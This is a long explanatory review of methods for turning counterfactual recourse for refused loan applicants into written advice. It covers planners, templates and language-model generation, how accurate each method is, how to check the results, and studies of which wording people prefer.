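Someone who receives a list of steps may wonder why she should take these and not others. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of a computer program that meets a given requirement, offers a partial answer. For recourse, the program is the plan, and each instruction is an action with an amount, such as raising monthly income by $500. The program has to end in approval.

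In one version, a learning program is trained on many refused cases until it can choose a good next action for almost any profile. It calculates how hard each action is from a graph of how features affect one another, so it tends to put first the actions that make later ones easier. A second stage records the program's choices and fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to each decision point. The trees then give an applicant's next action and the facts that led to it, such as a monthly income above $5,000 and a bachelor's degree.

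A lender could put this in the letter as "We suggest this step because you already have a degree." That reason accurately describes how the system picked the step, but it isn't evidence that the step will work. The trees only imitate the original planner, and for some people they fail to produce a working plan. They run without querying the lender's model, which makes them fast enough to use while the applicant waits, but the lender should still run the final profile through its model before sending the letter.

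A planner of this kind can recommend only the actions that someone has listed for it. Naumann and Ntoutsi define their actions by hand, and Singh and colleagues collected theirs from financial-advice websites. Even with a good list, the planner needs facts about the applicant, such as how much she still owes on her car. A loan that costs $3,200 a year might have $2,000 left on it or $12,000, and a planner given only the yearly payment would recommend paying it off either way.

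## How do templates turn the plan into sentences?

Under the lender's plan, the refused applicant would pay off her car loan to lower her debt ratio from 40% to 32%. The simplest way to put this in writing automatically is with a template, which is fixed text with gaps that a program fills from data.

*Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) gives the example "{train} is leaving {town} now", where the braces mark gaps that the program fills from a table. The program can use this template only when the train is about to leave, and needs others for trains that have already left or will leave later. So each template needs a rule for when to use it. In a loan letter, "If you pay off your {debt}, your debt ratio will fall to {target}" is right only for someone who has that debt and whose ratio would fall to that target.

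### Three stages

*Building Natural Language Generation Systems* describes programs that helped people write business letters and weather reports long before language models. In *Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) describe the classical method as six steps, which fit into three stages.

The program starts by choosing what to include and in what order. The loan plan contains several facts: the action, the fall in yearly payments from $16,000 to $12,800, the fall in the ratio, the new score, and the condition that her income must not drop. A lender might keep the action, the ratio and the condition, and put the action first because that is what she has to do. Next, the program plans the sentences, deciding which facts belong together and which template suits them. Finally it chooses the words, fills the gaps and corrects the grammar. The result might be:

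> If you pay off your car loan, your debt ratio will fall from 40% to 32%. That is low enough for this loan, as long as your income does not fall.

*Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed template system for recourse advice. The system starts from a target state, so it can be used after any of the usual search methods, but it has no list of actions to draw on. It writes one sentence per feature and then sorts the finished sentences, which works if each sentence makes sense by itself. In the message above, "That is low enough" would make no sense if the program moved it to the front.

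### What people write from the same numbers

Before designing their templates, Salimi and colleagues studied how people would write the advice. In October 2022 they recruited 33 undergraduates with no special knowledge of lending. Each student received four refused loan applications from a set of seven, each with a target state that changed four or five features, and wrote guidance for the applicants. One group saw the target states as tables and charts, and the other saw them as two basic automatically generated texts. The students produced 108 usable pieces of advice.

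Two researchers sorted the advice into themes, five about content and two about structure. The examples below apply each theme to the loan applicant, assuming she has to raise her income to $44,000 and reduce her ratio to 35.2%.

| Theme | Texts | How it would look for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Target values only | 39 | Raise your income to $44,000 and reduce your debt ratio to 35.2%. |
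| Vague action | 23 | Raise your income and reduce your debt ratio. |
| Partial list | 20 | Reduce your debt ratio to 35.2%. |
| Current and target values | 5 | Raise your income from $40,000 to $44,000 and reduce your debt ratio from 40% to 35.2%. |
| Current values for some features | 3 | Raise your income from $40,000 to $44,000 and reduce your debt ratio to 35.2%. |
| Numbered order | 12 | 1) Raise your income to $44,000. 2) Reduce your debt ratio to 35.2%. |
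| Inventive verbs | 4 | Negotiate a raise and pay off one of your debts. |

The counts add up to 106, which suggests that the researchers gave nearly every text only one label, even though the themes overlap. Their example of a numbered list also includes target values, so probably more than 39 texts included them.

At least 43 of the 108 texts left out an amount or a whole change that the applicant would need, although the students who wrote them had all the figures in front of them. Having a person write the advice therefore does not guarantee that it is complete. Few texts included current values, though at least eight did.

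Salimi and colleagues singled out only four texts for using more inventive verbs than "increase" and "decrease". In one, a student advised a customer to "negotiate to have their charge off removed" (a charge-off is a debt that a lender has written off as a loss). Negotiating is a real action, but it wasn't in the computed target state. The student made it up, and it may or may not be good advice.

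The study also looked at the order in which students mentioned the changes. One of the two automatic texts listed the most influential features first, as measured by SHAP score. The other grouped the changes by verb, with all the increases together and all the decreases together. The students who saw these texts mostly grouped their own advice by verb too. The order of their advice had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the grouped text and 0.35 with the SHAP order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

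Salimi and colleagues took this as a preference for grouping by verb. The evidence is fairly weak, because these students had just read a text arranged that way, and only 55% of them ranked it above the other text. The students who saw tables and charts did not follow the SHAP order to any significant extent, but the researchers report no figure for whether those students grouped by verb. People may group by verb without prompting, but there is no evidence of that in this study.

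### Four categories of feature

The templates depend on what kind of feature has to change. Salimi and colleagues use much the same three groups as Karimi and colleagues, but split the unchangeable features by whether they are sensitive. They applied these categories to 131 features from six datasets in health, education and finance. The third template below is slightly shortened.

| Category | Example | Template | Features, out of 131 |
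|---|---|---|---|
| Directly changeable | Loan amount requested | {Reduce} {feature} from {current} to {target} | 9 |
| Indirectly changeable | Debt ratio | {Take} {steps} to {reduce} {feature} from {current} to {target} | 72 |
| Unchangeable, not sensitive | Length of credit history | Having {target} for {feature} would give a {higher} chance of {approval} than {current} | 38 |
| Unchangeable, sensitive | Age, race | Your {feature} has contributed to {outcome} | 12 |

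The first two templates also have a version without the current value. Sentences about changeable features go first, as a numbered list, and SHAP scores determine the order within each category. The message opens with the number of changes and closes with something like "Good luck with your loan!"

Only 9 of the 131 features are directly changeable, so advice that treats them all as if they were will usually be wrong. Over half of the features fall into the second category, and their template uses the phrase "take steps" without listing any.

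The last template, which gives no values, can help a person check the system for bias. Salimi and colleagues want sensitive features kept visible for this purpose. If a program produced "Your race has contributed to rejection", the lender should hold the letter and investigate the model.

### The loan example through the templates

With the target ratio of 32%, the basic version is one short sentence:

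> Reduce your debt ratio to 32%.

The debt ratio is indirectly changeable, so the fuller template gives:

> Take steps to reduce your debt ratio from 40% to 32%.

An unchangeable feature makes things harder. Suppose the lender also counts length of credit history, and the applicant has had credit for five years:

$$\text{score}=0.04\times\text{income}-0.05\times\text{debt ratio}+0.02\times(\text{years of credit}-5)$$

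Her score is still −0.4. A search that lets every feature change might return a ratio of 36% and a credit history of 15 years, since 1.6 − 1.8 + 0.2 = 0. The templates would turn this into:

> Take steps to reduce your debt ratio from 40% to 36%. Having 15 years of credit history would give a higher chance of approval than 5 years.

The advice is now wrong, although it is polite and doesn't tell her to acquire ten more years of credit history. If she lowers her ratio to 36%, her score will be 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 and the lender will refuse her again. The target state was valid only with both changes, and the template has phrased one of them as a comment.

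The lender can avoid this by fixing the unchangeable feature before the search, as Ustun and colleagues do, and not afterwards in the wording. The search then returns a ratio of 32%, and the letter can mention credit history without misleading her:

> Take steps to reduce your debt ratio from 40% to 32%. A longer credit history would also have helped, but you can get this loan without one.

### How people rated the templates

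In a second study, Salimi and colleagues compared their new templates with a baseline that treated every feature as changeable. For a student with low marks, for example, the baseline's advice was to change the parents' level of education to a bachelor's degree. The new templates described the parents' education as a contributing factor.

The study covered heart disease, credit risk and student performance, with two cases in each. The researchers recruited 60 people online with relevant knowledge, 20 per domain, and assigned ten to each version, though not at random. They dropped six who failed an attention check, leaving 54. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 on how well worded it was (articulation), how acceptable and how feasible it was, and how well it handled sensitive characteristics.

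The new templates had higher average ratings throughout, but most of the differences were not statistically significant:

| Rating | Health | Education | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Significant gain | Significant gain | Significant gain |
| Acceptability | Significant gain | Significant gain | Not significant |
| Articulation | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
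| Sensitivity | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Five of the twelve results are significant. Salimi and colleagues write in their abstract that most domains showed significant gains on all four ratings, but their detailed results support this only for feasibility and acceptability.

The lack of a clear gain in sensitivity is surprising, since the baseline advised people to change their age or sex. One participant called the advice to change sex "highly unethical". But with about nine people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The paper also reports using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired ratings, although different people rated the two versions.

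The gain in feasibility is easier to believe but less informative. Almost anyone would find "reduce your blood pressure" more feasible than "reduce your age", so the result is weak evidence about the wording of advice that people could follow. A baseline whose search already excluded unchangeable features would have been a better test.

Participants' comments were more useful to a writer. People who saw the new templates still wanted to know how to make the changes, especially in finance. One asked for "suggestions for how to decrease their resting BP". Another pointed out that a homeowner told to switch to renting would have to sell the house. Others complained about capital letters, unclear feature names and units of measurement. A lender could fix all of these with a list of plain names for its columns.

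### The wording choices a template fixes

Whoever writes a template makes several decisions once, and every applicant then receives them.

| Choice | One wording | Another wording | What it changes for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Reduce your debt ratio | Pay off your car loan | Whether she learns what to do |
| Current value | To 32% | From 40% to 32% | Whether she sees how far she has to go |
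| Amount | To 32% or less | Lower than it is now | Whether she knows when she has done enough |
| Order | Income first, then debt | Debt first, then income | Which change she is likely to start with |
| Tense | We would have approved your loan | We will approve your loan | Whether she has an explanation or a promise |

With two options for each of five choices, a short message has 32 possible versions. Salimi and colleagues compared only two combinations of these choices, so their ratings can't show which choices matter.

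Showing the current value also lets the applicant spot errors in the lender's data, for example if the letter gives her ratio as 40% and she knows it is 30%.

Verbs can go wrong in less obvious ways. Salimi and colleagues list "increase", "improve" and "raise" as interchangeable words for an upward change. That works for income, but if a program used "improve" to mean a higher debt ratio, most readers would understand the opposite. Their lists also allow "Negotiate measures to reduce your debt ratio", which sounds unnatural. It seems better to choose a verb for each feature than to rotate synonyms for variety.

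Writing "to 32%" could suggest that she has to hit that exact figure. "32% or less" makes clear that she can go lower, but it is true only if the model approves every lower ratio. Cheon and colleagues found models that approve someone at one value and refuse them at another further in the same direction, so the lender should check the range before writing "or less".

A numbered list looks like a sequence. If SHAP scores set the order, step 1 is only the feature that weighed most in the model's decision. Changing that feature might take the longest, or might depend on completing step 3 first. A lender should number the changes if it has calculated an order with one of the planning methods described earlier. Otherwise, it should use bullet points and say whether the applicant needs to make all the changes or can choose between them.

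The tense affects what the lender is claiming. "We would have approved your loan with a ratio of 32%" is about a decision already made, and the lender can check it by running the model. "We will approve your loan if you reach 32%" is true only if the lender keeps the same model, nothing else about the applicant gets worse, and she passes any later checks. Like the template for a departing train, this second template needs a rule for when to use it, perhaps only when the lender has promised to honour the target until a certain date. Without such a promise, a lender could write "Under our present rules, a ratio of 32% would be enough."

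None of the four feature templates has a blank for what must stay the same, so the lender itself has to add the condition about the applicant's income. The extra words make the advice less simple. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which tested explanations of automated devices in smart environments, reports a trade-off between the simpler language of causal explanations and the more useful content of counterfactual ones.

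### What templates cannot do

Van Miltenburg and Lin think rules and templates are still the most reliable way to generate text that nobody will check, because they don't invent facts. A template will copy the figure 32 from the data into the letter correctly every time. But if the search returns bad advice, the template will still express it in fluent sentences. The next section covers whether language models can copy facts as reliably.

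A template would word bad advice as smoothly as good advice. *Show Me How* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm advising a young overweight patient to lower a health risk by exercising less. Salimi, in *Natural XAI*, warns of advice to work fewer hours and earn more. *Show Me How* recommends rules that correct such results before they reach the patient. A lender might have a rule that blocks any advice to miss payments or borrow more.

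Templates can also produce ungrammatical sentences. "Your {feature} has contributed to {outcome}" works for "age" but produces "Your missed payments has contributed". If the outcome is copied directly from the published list, the sentence can end in "contributed to rejected". Van Deemter and colleagues note that many template systems lack general rules for agreement, but argue that this limitation isn't inherent because designers can add such rules. They argue similarly against the common complaint that templates are hard to maintain and produce monotonous text. Handwritten wording has an advantage when a phrase applies only under very specific conditions, as is often the case in refusal letters.

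The number of templates is harder to control. Longer fixed passages read better, but each one covers fewer situations, so the lender needs more of them. The phrase "If you pay off your car loan" needs one version for someone with a single loan, another for someone with three, and something else for someone who has only mortgage debt.

A template also can't respond when the applicant writes back that she has no savings to clear the loan. Salimi, Wiratunga and Corsar, who developed the 2023 templates with a fourth researcher, later built a loan chatbot that can. The chatbot, described in *Agentic CBR in Action*, uses a language model to manage the conversation and adjust the wording, while separate programs make the loan decision, find the changes and supply the templates. If an applicant rejects a suggestion, the chatbot marks the feature it involved as unchangeable for them and searches again.

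The sample letter in the paper shows both good and bad wording. It tells the applicant to raise monthly income "to at least $5,000 (currently $4,200)", which gives a clear minimum and the present figure. It then advises reducing the loan request "closer to $10,000 (currently $15,000)", which sets no clear maximum. An applicant who asked for $13,000 would have followed this advice and might still be rejected.

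Salimi and colleagues planned to test the chatbot with about 40 people but had no results when they described it in June 2025. When the chatbot's search fails, it replies, "Given the constraints, no feasible changes can overturn the decision." But the published search only copies values from a similar case that the model approves, so other changes might still work. A lender could truthfully send that reply after an exhaustive search like the one by Ustun and colleagues, but after this search the lender should say only that it has not found a change that would work.

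## Can language models write the advice accurately?

Recent language models copy most numbers correctly, but they can still leave out a change the applicant needs or add advice that nobody computed. How often they make these errors depends on the task. A lender could give the model a computed target, such as a debt ratio of 32%, and have it write the letter. The lender could also have the model propose changes and use the lending system to test each one. Or the language model could make the lending decision itself and then write what would have changed it. This last task is the hardest, because no other program has worked out the answer.

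### Rewording a computed change

Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, built an early pipeline for this with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. They used census records and a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with a prediction of low income standing in for a refusal. The pipeline has four steps and a test:

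1. DiCE, a widely used search program that returns several different target states at once, finds one, three or five of them for a person.
2. GPT-4o receives the person's row and the target states, and lists the main causes of the different result.
3. GPT-4o writes a short program that counts how many target states contain each cause. The researchers run it to rank the causes.
4. GPT-4o receives all of this and writes advice in plain language.
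5. For the test, GPT-4o receives the original row, the advice and a description of the columns, but not the target states. It fills in a new row, and the classifier judges it.

The test converts data to text and then back to data. If the advice has lost something important, the new row should fail.

The paper's worked example shows how errors can enter the advice. A married 41-year-old man with a school education does blue-collar work for 30 hours a week. GPT-4o sensibly advised more education first, since three of his five target states include it. But one target state makes him both divorced and a professional, and GPT-4o split this into two causes. It then wrote that divorced people earn more "even with the same education and occupation", although the only target state in which he is divorced also changes his occupation. The counting program could not detect this error because it counts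 each value separately. GPT-4o also wrote that working more hours can help, although the only target states that change his hours cut them, to 16 and 19. Another target state changes his sex to female, which neither the list of causes nor the numbered advice mentions.

This advice passed the closed-loop test. GPT-4o filled in a row for a self-employed professional with a bachelor's degree, and the classifier predicted a high income. That row combines three changes that do not appear together in any of the five target states, so the prediction is not evidence that any single recommendation would work.

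Over 100 people, the share of new rows that passed was:

| Prompt | 1 target state | 3 target states | 5 target states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 86% | 84% | 93% |
| One worked example | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Three sets of advice combined into one | not tested | not tested | 72% |

These figures probably overstate the quality of the text. GPT-4o read its own advice, and between 10% and 27% of the rows it filled in matched real records in this well-known dataset, so it may have memorized some of them. The test is still a good idea, but a stricter version would use a different reader, change only what the text explicitly tells the person to change, and test recommendations separately when the text presents them as alternatives.

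More recent models make few mistakes with the numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 on turning tables of SHAP scores into prose. Every model stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset. But 90% accuracy is poor for a letter that contains several values. If each value had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a letter with four values would be entirely correct only 66% of the time.

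The models had more trouble with direction, meaning whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a "critical" credit history, but the models tended to present these values as reasons for refusal. Across the datasets, 86% of direction errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad result. *How good is my story?* (2024) had already found signs of the same tendency in older models. When the researchers reversed the directions in the input table, some models' narratives still matched the original directions up to 30% of the time, whereas ordinary mistakes would explain about 4%.

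This could be serious for recourse advice. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who could get a loan only by earning less, and a language model might well change that to earning more. The advice would then look sensible but be wrong, and it would hide an oddity that the lender should investigate.

### Harder things to put into words

*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues, 2025) applies language models to networks of scientific papers linked by citations, which are more complicated than loan data. A classifier assigns each paper a topic, and a search program removes links or words until the topic changes. The language model then has to describe what changed.

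Giorgi and colleagues had the model fill in a fixed form as well as write an explanation, so that its output could be checked. The form has fields for the paper, its old and new topics, and its words and neighbouring papers before and after the change. Six measures compare entries in the form with the true data, and each gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, scored zero on everything. The largest, with 14 billion, did best on one of the two datasets when the search had changed only words. It named the right paper in 88% of cases and the right new topic in 87%, but listed the paper's new words correctly in only 48%, partly because one wrong word in a long list counts as a failure. The 7-billion model often did worse than the 3-billion one.

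People rated the clarity of the explanations at 4.3 out of 5 when the search had changed words and 2.9 when it had removed links. They saw only explanations that had passed at least five of the six checks, so these ratings don't describe the model's typical output. The checks cover only the form. A model could enter a debt ratio of 32 in the form and write 23 in the letter, so a lender using this method would need to check the letter too.

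Summarising a long list is a different problem because a summary has to leave things out. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) studied film recommendations in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*. Their counterfactual is the set of films a person would have to remove from their viewing history to push the top recommendation out of the top five. The set usually contains 10 to 21 films, so a language model condenses it into a phrase such as "because you watched adventure romances from 1995".

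Their measure of correctness is the average match between the phrase and the films in the counterfactual. Informativeness subtracts the average match with the rest of the person's history:

$$\text{informativeness}=\text{match}(\text{films that mattered})-\text{match}(\text{other films})$$

The phrase "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" scored 0.25 for correctness and −0.20 for informativeness, which means it matched only 25% of the films that made a difference but 45% of those that did not.

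The three models were small and open, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Without extra training, their average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 and their average linguistic quality from 0.62 to 0.91. The phrase about adventure romances got full marks for language and 0.12 for correctness. Training the models on pairs of better and worse phrases raised correctness in nearly every setting, to 0.52 at most, but often made the language worse. Cahlik and colleagues conclude that the summaries stay grounded in the counterfactual, which seems generous when the typical phrase fits fewer than half of the films. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no short phrase will fit twenty assorted films. But even a small loss of accuracy is unacceptable in recourse advice, because a person who makes most of the required changes may still be refused.

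### Explaining a refusal from written rules

Some organisations decide by fixed rules, and a language model can read those rules and explain a refusal without a computed target. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, published in November, Arunkumar (2026) tested how well this works with 20 models, from small open ones released in 2024 to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are close to the best now available. The study used seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and three US benefits: food assistance, public housing and student aid.

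In one case, a family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies them. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that their assets were too high but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused again.

Arunkumar defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that is enough to guarantee refusal. Let $R_1,\dots,R_n$ be all the reasons in a case, leaving aside the facts that define what the person is asking for. If $\Delta$ is the set of other facts that the explanation cites, some change to them can reverse the decision exactly when

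$$\Delta\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i$$

The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every reason. The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, and an explanation that cites only assets misses the second.

These are the shares of explanations that met this condition in cases with several reasons:

| Models | Share that could lead to approval |
|---|---|
| Open, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 0.23 to 0.70 |
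| Open, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.92 to 0.99 |

The commercial models' average score fell to 0.84 in cases with four or more reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 0.90, by 0.14 to 0.61. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference.

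The condition is also lenient, because an explanation passes if *any* change to the cited facts would work, even one that the text never suggests. For a stricter test, Arunkumar asked 13 mostly small models to address the person directly. Another model extracted the specific changes they proposed, and a program made exactly those changes to the application. The advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model.

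Arunkumar also gave three small models from 2024 and 2025 the smallest change that would work, but their advice still worked as written only 30% to 69% of the time. Some of these failures may be errors by the model that extracted the changes, since nobody checked that step by hand. Arunkumar did not give the commercial models this change, and they would probably do much better with it.

### Searching with the decision system as a checker

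A language model's mistakes matter less if another program tests every suggestion. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) uses this approach to find as many different target states as possible. Its main experiments use GLM-5.3.

The method builds a tree that starts from the applicant's row. At each step, the program picks a row in the tree and shows it to the language model, along with recent suggestions and their results. The language model proposes five edits, each changing up to three features. The program discards any edit that alters an immutable feature or breaks another limit, and the decision model tests the rest. Rows that the decision model rejects stay in the tree, so the search can build on those that came close to approval. In the loan example, a ratio of 36% with an income of $40,000 scores −0.2. A later edit could start from that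 row and raise income to $45,000, bringing the score to 0.

To pick the next row, the program works down from the top of the tree. At each level it chooses the branch $n$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{W(n)}{N(n)}+\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(n)}}$$

Here $N$ counts visits and $W$ is the total reward so far. The first term is larger for branches that have done well, and the second is larger for branches that the program has hardly tried. Suppose the parent has had six visits. A branch with five visits and an average reward of 0.5 scores about 1.35, and one with a single visit and a reward of 0.3 scores about 2.19, so the program tries the second branch.

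The reward combines the decision model's estimated probability of approval with scores for small changes, few changes and novelty. The program then sharply reduces this reward for rows with a low estimated probability. A row with a 30% probability keeps about 12% of its reward, and one with a 70% probability keeps about 88%.

Tabei compared the method with DiCE on 400 people from four datasets, three of them about credit or loans. The tree search could call the language model up to 30 times per person, and DiCE could test up to 10,000 candidates.

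| | Tree search | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Different target states per person | 75.2 | 21.0 |
| People with at least one, out of 400 | 395 | 398 |
| Features changed (range of dataset averages) | 3.7 to 4.7 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Candidates tested per person | 127 | 10,000 |
| Time per person | 232 seconds | 1 second |

Every target state the tree search returns is valid for the model it was tested against, so the language model's errors slow the search but don't make its results less accurate. But 75 options are too many for a letter, and DiCE's options require about half as many changes. Limiting each edit to one feature reduced the tree search's average to 2.8 changes, which is still more than DiCE's. The approach would be more attractive if a language model's general knowledge led it to suggest changes that people find more realistic, but Tabei has not yet tested that with people.

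### Asking a model about its own decision

If a language model refused the loan, a lender might ask it what would have changed its answer. In September 2025, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* on seven models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The researchers chose tasks small enough that they could collect a model's decision on every possible case. In one task, the model uses a person's age and level of education to decide whether they earn over $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels, there are 1,920 possible people. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with four features each. With every decision collected, they could take any case and find the nearest one that the model would decide differently.

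They then asked the model to change each case so that its own decision would change. An answer is valid if the model, seeing the changed case in a fresh conversation, does decide the other way. Its excess distance is

$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^*)$$

where $x$ is the original case, $x'$ is the model's answer and $x^*$ is the nearest case that would have worked. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 separates opposite corners of the dataset.

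With no further instructions, the models gave valid answers, but the changes they proposed were far larger than necessary. All of o3's answers were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would raise a cheaper house's value above $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. In the loan example, this would be like telling the applicant to reduce her debt ratio to zero.

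When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were close to the smallest change possible, but no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

The models seem not to have predicted their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 samples of reasoning by one DeepSeek model, and telling that model to try raised its share of valid answers only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the invalid answers, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions were also stable, and 91% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under 50 rewordings of the original question.

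Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They asked ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to edit a text to change their own classification of it. On film reviews, the largest Llama model succeeded 89% of the time and the smallest 4%. Across all their tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

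The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, not how far the edit was from the smallest one that would work. Advice about a debt ratio also needs an exact threshold, while changing "dull" to "engaging" in a review does not. One of their prompts first asked the model which words had caused its decision and then let it change only those. This prompt produced the most natural-looking edits, and they were usually smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked. But it was not the most reliable prompt, and with it the largest Qwen model's success rate on reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

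Even the second study tested models from 2024, so neither study shows how well today's best models can predict their own decisions. For now, a lender that uses a language model to decide should treat it like any other opaque model. The lender should run the model on changed applications to find a target state, and give the applicant only one that the model has approved.

### Errors to test for

Suppose the computed target is an income of $44,000 and a debt ratio of 35.2%, which gives a score of exactly 0. A language model could get the letter wrong in four ways.

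| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or direction | "Raise your income to $44,000 and reduce your debt ratio to 38%." | Extract each value and compare it with the target |
| Omitted change | "Reduce your debt ratio to 35.2%." | Apply only the stated changes and run the lender's model |
| Invented action | "Pay off your credit card", when she has none | Match each action to the plan and to her records |
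| Advice beyond what was computed | "Working longer hours will also help." | Require a source in the plan for every claim |

A program can do most of the first check. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (March 2026), a language model reads a finished explanation of SHAP scores and extracts each feature's rank, direction and value. A simple rule compares these with the original table, and any mismatch goes back for correction. The model can leave a value blank if the text doesn't state it, which is reasonable for a general explanation, but a checker for recourse advice should treat a missing target as an error.

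Running the lender's model catches omitted changes as well as wrong numbers. If the advice lowers the ratio to 35.2% but leaves out the income change, the income stays at $40,000, the score is −0.16 and the applicant fails. If it includes both changes but gives the ratio as 38%, the score is −0.14, which also fails. The extraction step can make mistakes too, though they seem fairly rare. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and in 95% of cases the facts extracted by a small model led to the same verdict as the hand labels on whether those facts could reverse the decision.

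Checking the numbers in a letter can miss an action that the language model invented, so the actions need a separate check. For example, the lender's model has no column for credit cards, so a letter that tells the applicant to pay off a card and reach a ratio of 35.2% will pass the number check whether or not she has a card. The safest approach is to let the language model choose only from the actions in the plan, and to reject any draft that contains others.

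Advice that goes beyond the plan is harder to detect automatically because it can be a vague aside or a promise of approval. Some of it can be turned into a changed data row and tested. The rest should be removed unless a person approves it. Extra drafting may improve the text but can't replace these checks. For example, *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has a small model write three drafts and a second model combine them. The second model could still add a new claim.

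A lender might also ask another language model to review the letter, but the accuracy of the review depends heavily on how the question is worded. Arunkumar had three models rate explanations of refusals, and measured how well the ratings separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that could not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a high rating and scored only 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A lender that can run its own decision model doesn't need a reviewer for this second question.

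### Predicting how people will rate the advice

A lender can't learn from accuracy checks whether the advice will seem reasonable. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict this. They had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight qualities, including feasibility, completeness and fairness, and excluded ten people whose answers looked unreliable. They then sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high and used models from 2023 and 2024 to predict these levels.

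Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Without training on the ratings, GPT-4 was right up to 63% of the time. After training, Llama 3 70B was right 85% of the time when it had already seen other ratings of the same explanations, and 81% of the time on six explanations that were new to it.

On those six, it predicted understandability perfectly, but this was easy because the researchers had worded every explanation clearly and none had a low average. It got feasibility right 67% of the time and trust only 50%, no better than before training. Trust means believing that the suggested changes would bring about the result. The lender can check whether the changes would work, but it would still have to ask people whether they believe that.

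## Do people want to be told what to do?

Most people prefer a refusal that includes a specific action when the action concerns debts or credit cards, but they are divided when it concerns their job. The applicant with a debt ratio of 40% would probably welcome "Pay off your car loan", but "Find a better job" might well annoy her.

### Three ways to word the same refusal

Much of the evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who also proposed the planning model for choosing a person's actions. They wrote fifteen loan scenarios, each with three messages. One message gave only the target, another added a specific action, and the third added a general kind of action. They padded the target-only message with background so all three were about the same length.

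In one scenario, the lender refuses Julie because her debt ratio is 52%. She earns $55,000 and has a car loan and a mortgage. In another, it refuses Evan because he earns only $30,000. These are shortened versions of their messages:

| Wording | Julie | Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | With a debt ratio below 33%, you would have got the loan. | With an income above $42,000, you could have got the loan. |
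| Specific action | You need a ratio of 33%. Paying off your car loan will take you below that. | You need more than $42,000. You could get a promotion, a second job or a new job. |
| General action | You need a ratio of 33%. Reducing your total debt could get you there. | You need more than $42,000. You should find ways to increase your income. |

Seventy people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, ranked the three messages in every scenario and gave their reasons. The researchers dropped those whose reasons were missing, repetitive or irrelevant, which left 54 people and 810 first choices. The specific action got 396 of these, the general action 214 and the target alone 200. People ranked the target alone last just over half the time. One participant called it honest but thought it would "leave the customer wondering what to do next".

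These totals understate how much people preferred specific actions after a refusal, because the lender had approved the loan in six of the fifteen scenarios. In those six, the "advice" described how the customer could have lost the loan. Amir, for example, learned that a card limit above $5,000 would have led to a refusal, and that he could exceed that amount by asking for a higher limit. In the nine refusals, 55% of first choices went to the specific action, 25% to the general one and 20% to the target alone. In the approvals, the shares were 40%, 28% and 31%.

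The same team later studied predictions about employees and again found that people preferred both kinds of directive to a target alone.

### Which actions people liked

The nine refusals differed a good deal. This table gives the number of participants, out of 54, who made each choice:

| Reason for refusal | Specific action | Specific first | General first | Target only first | Specific last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
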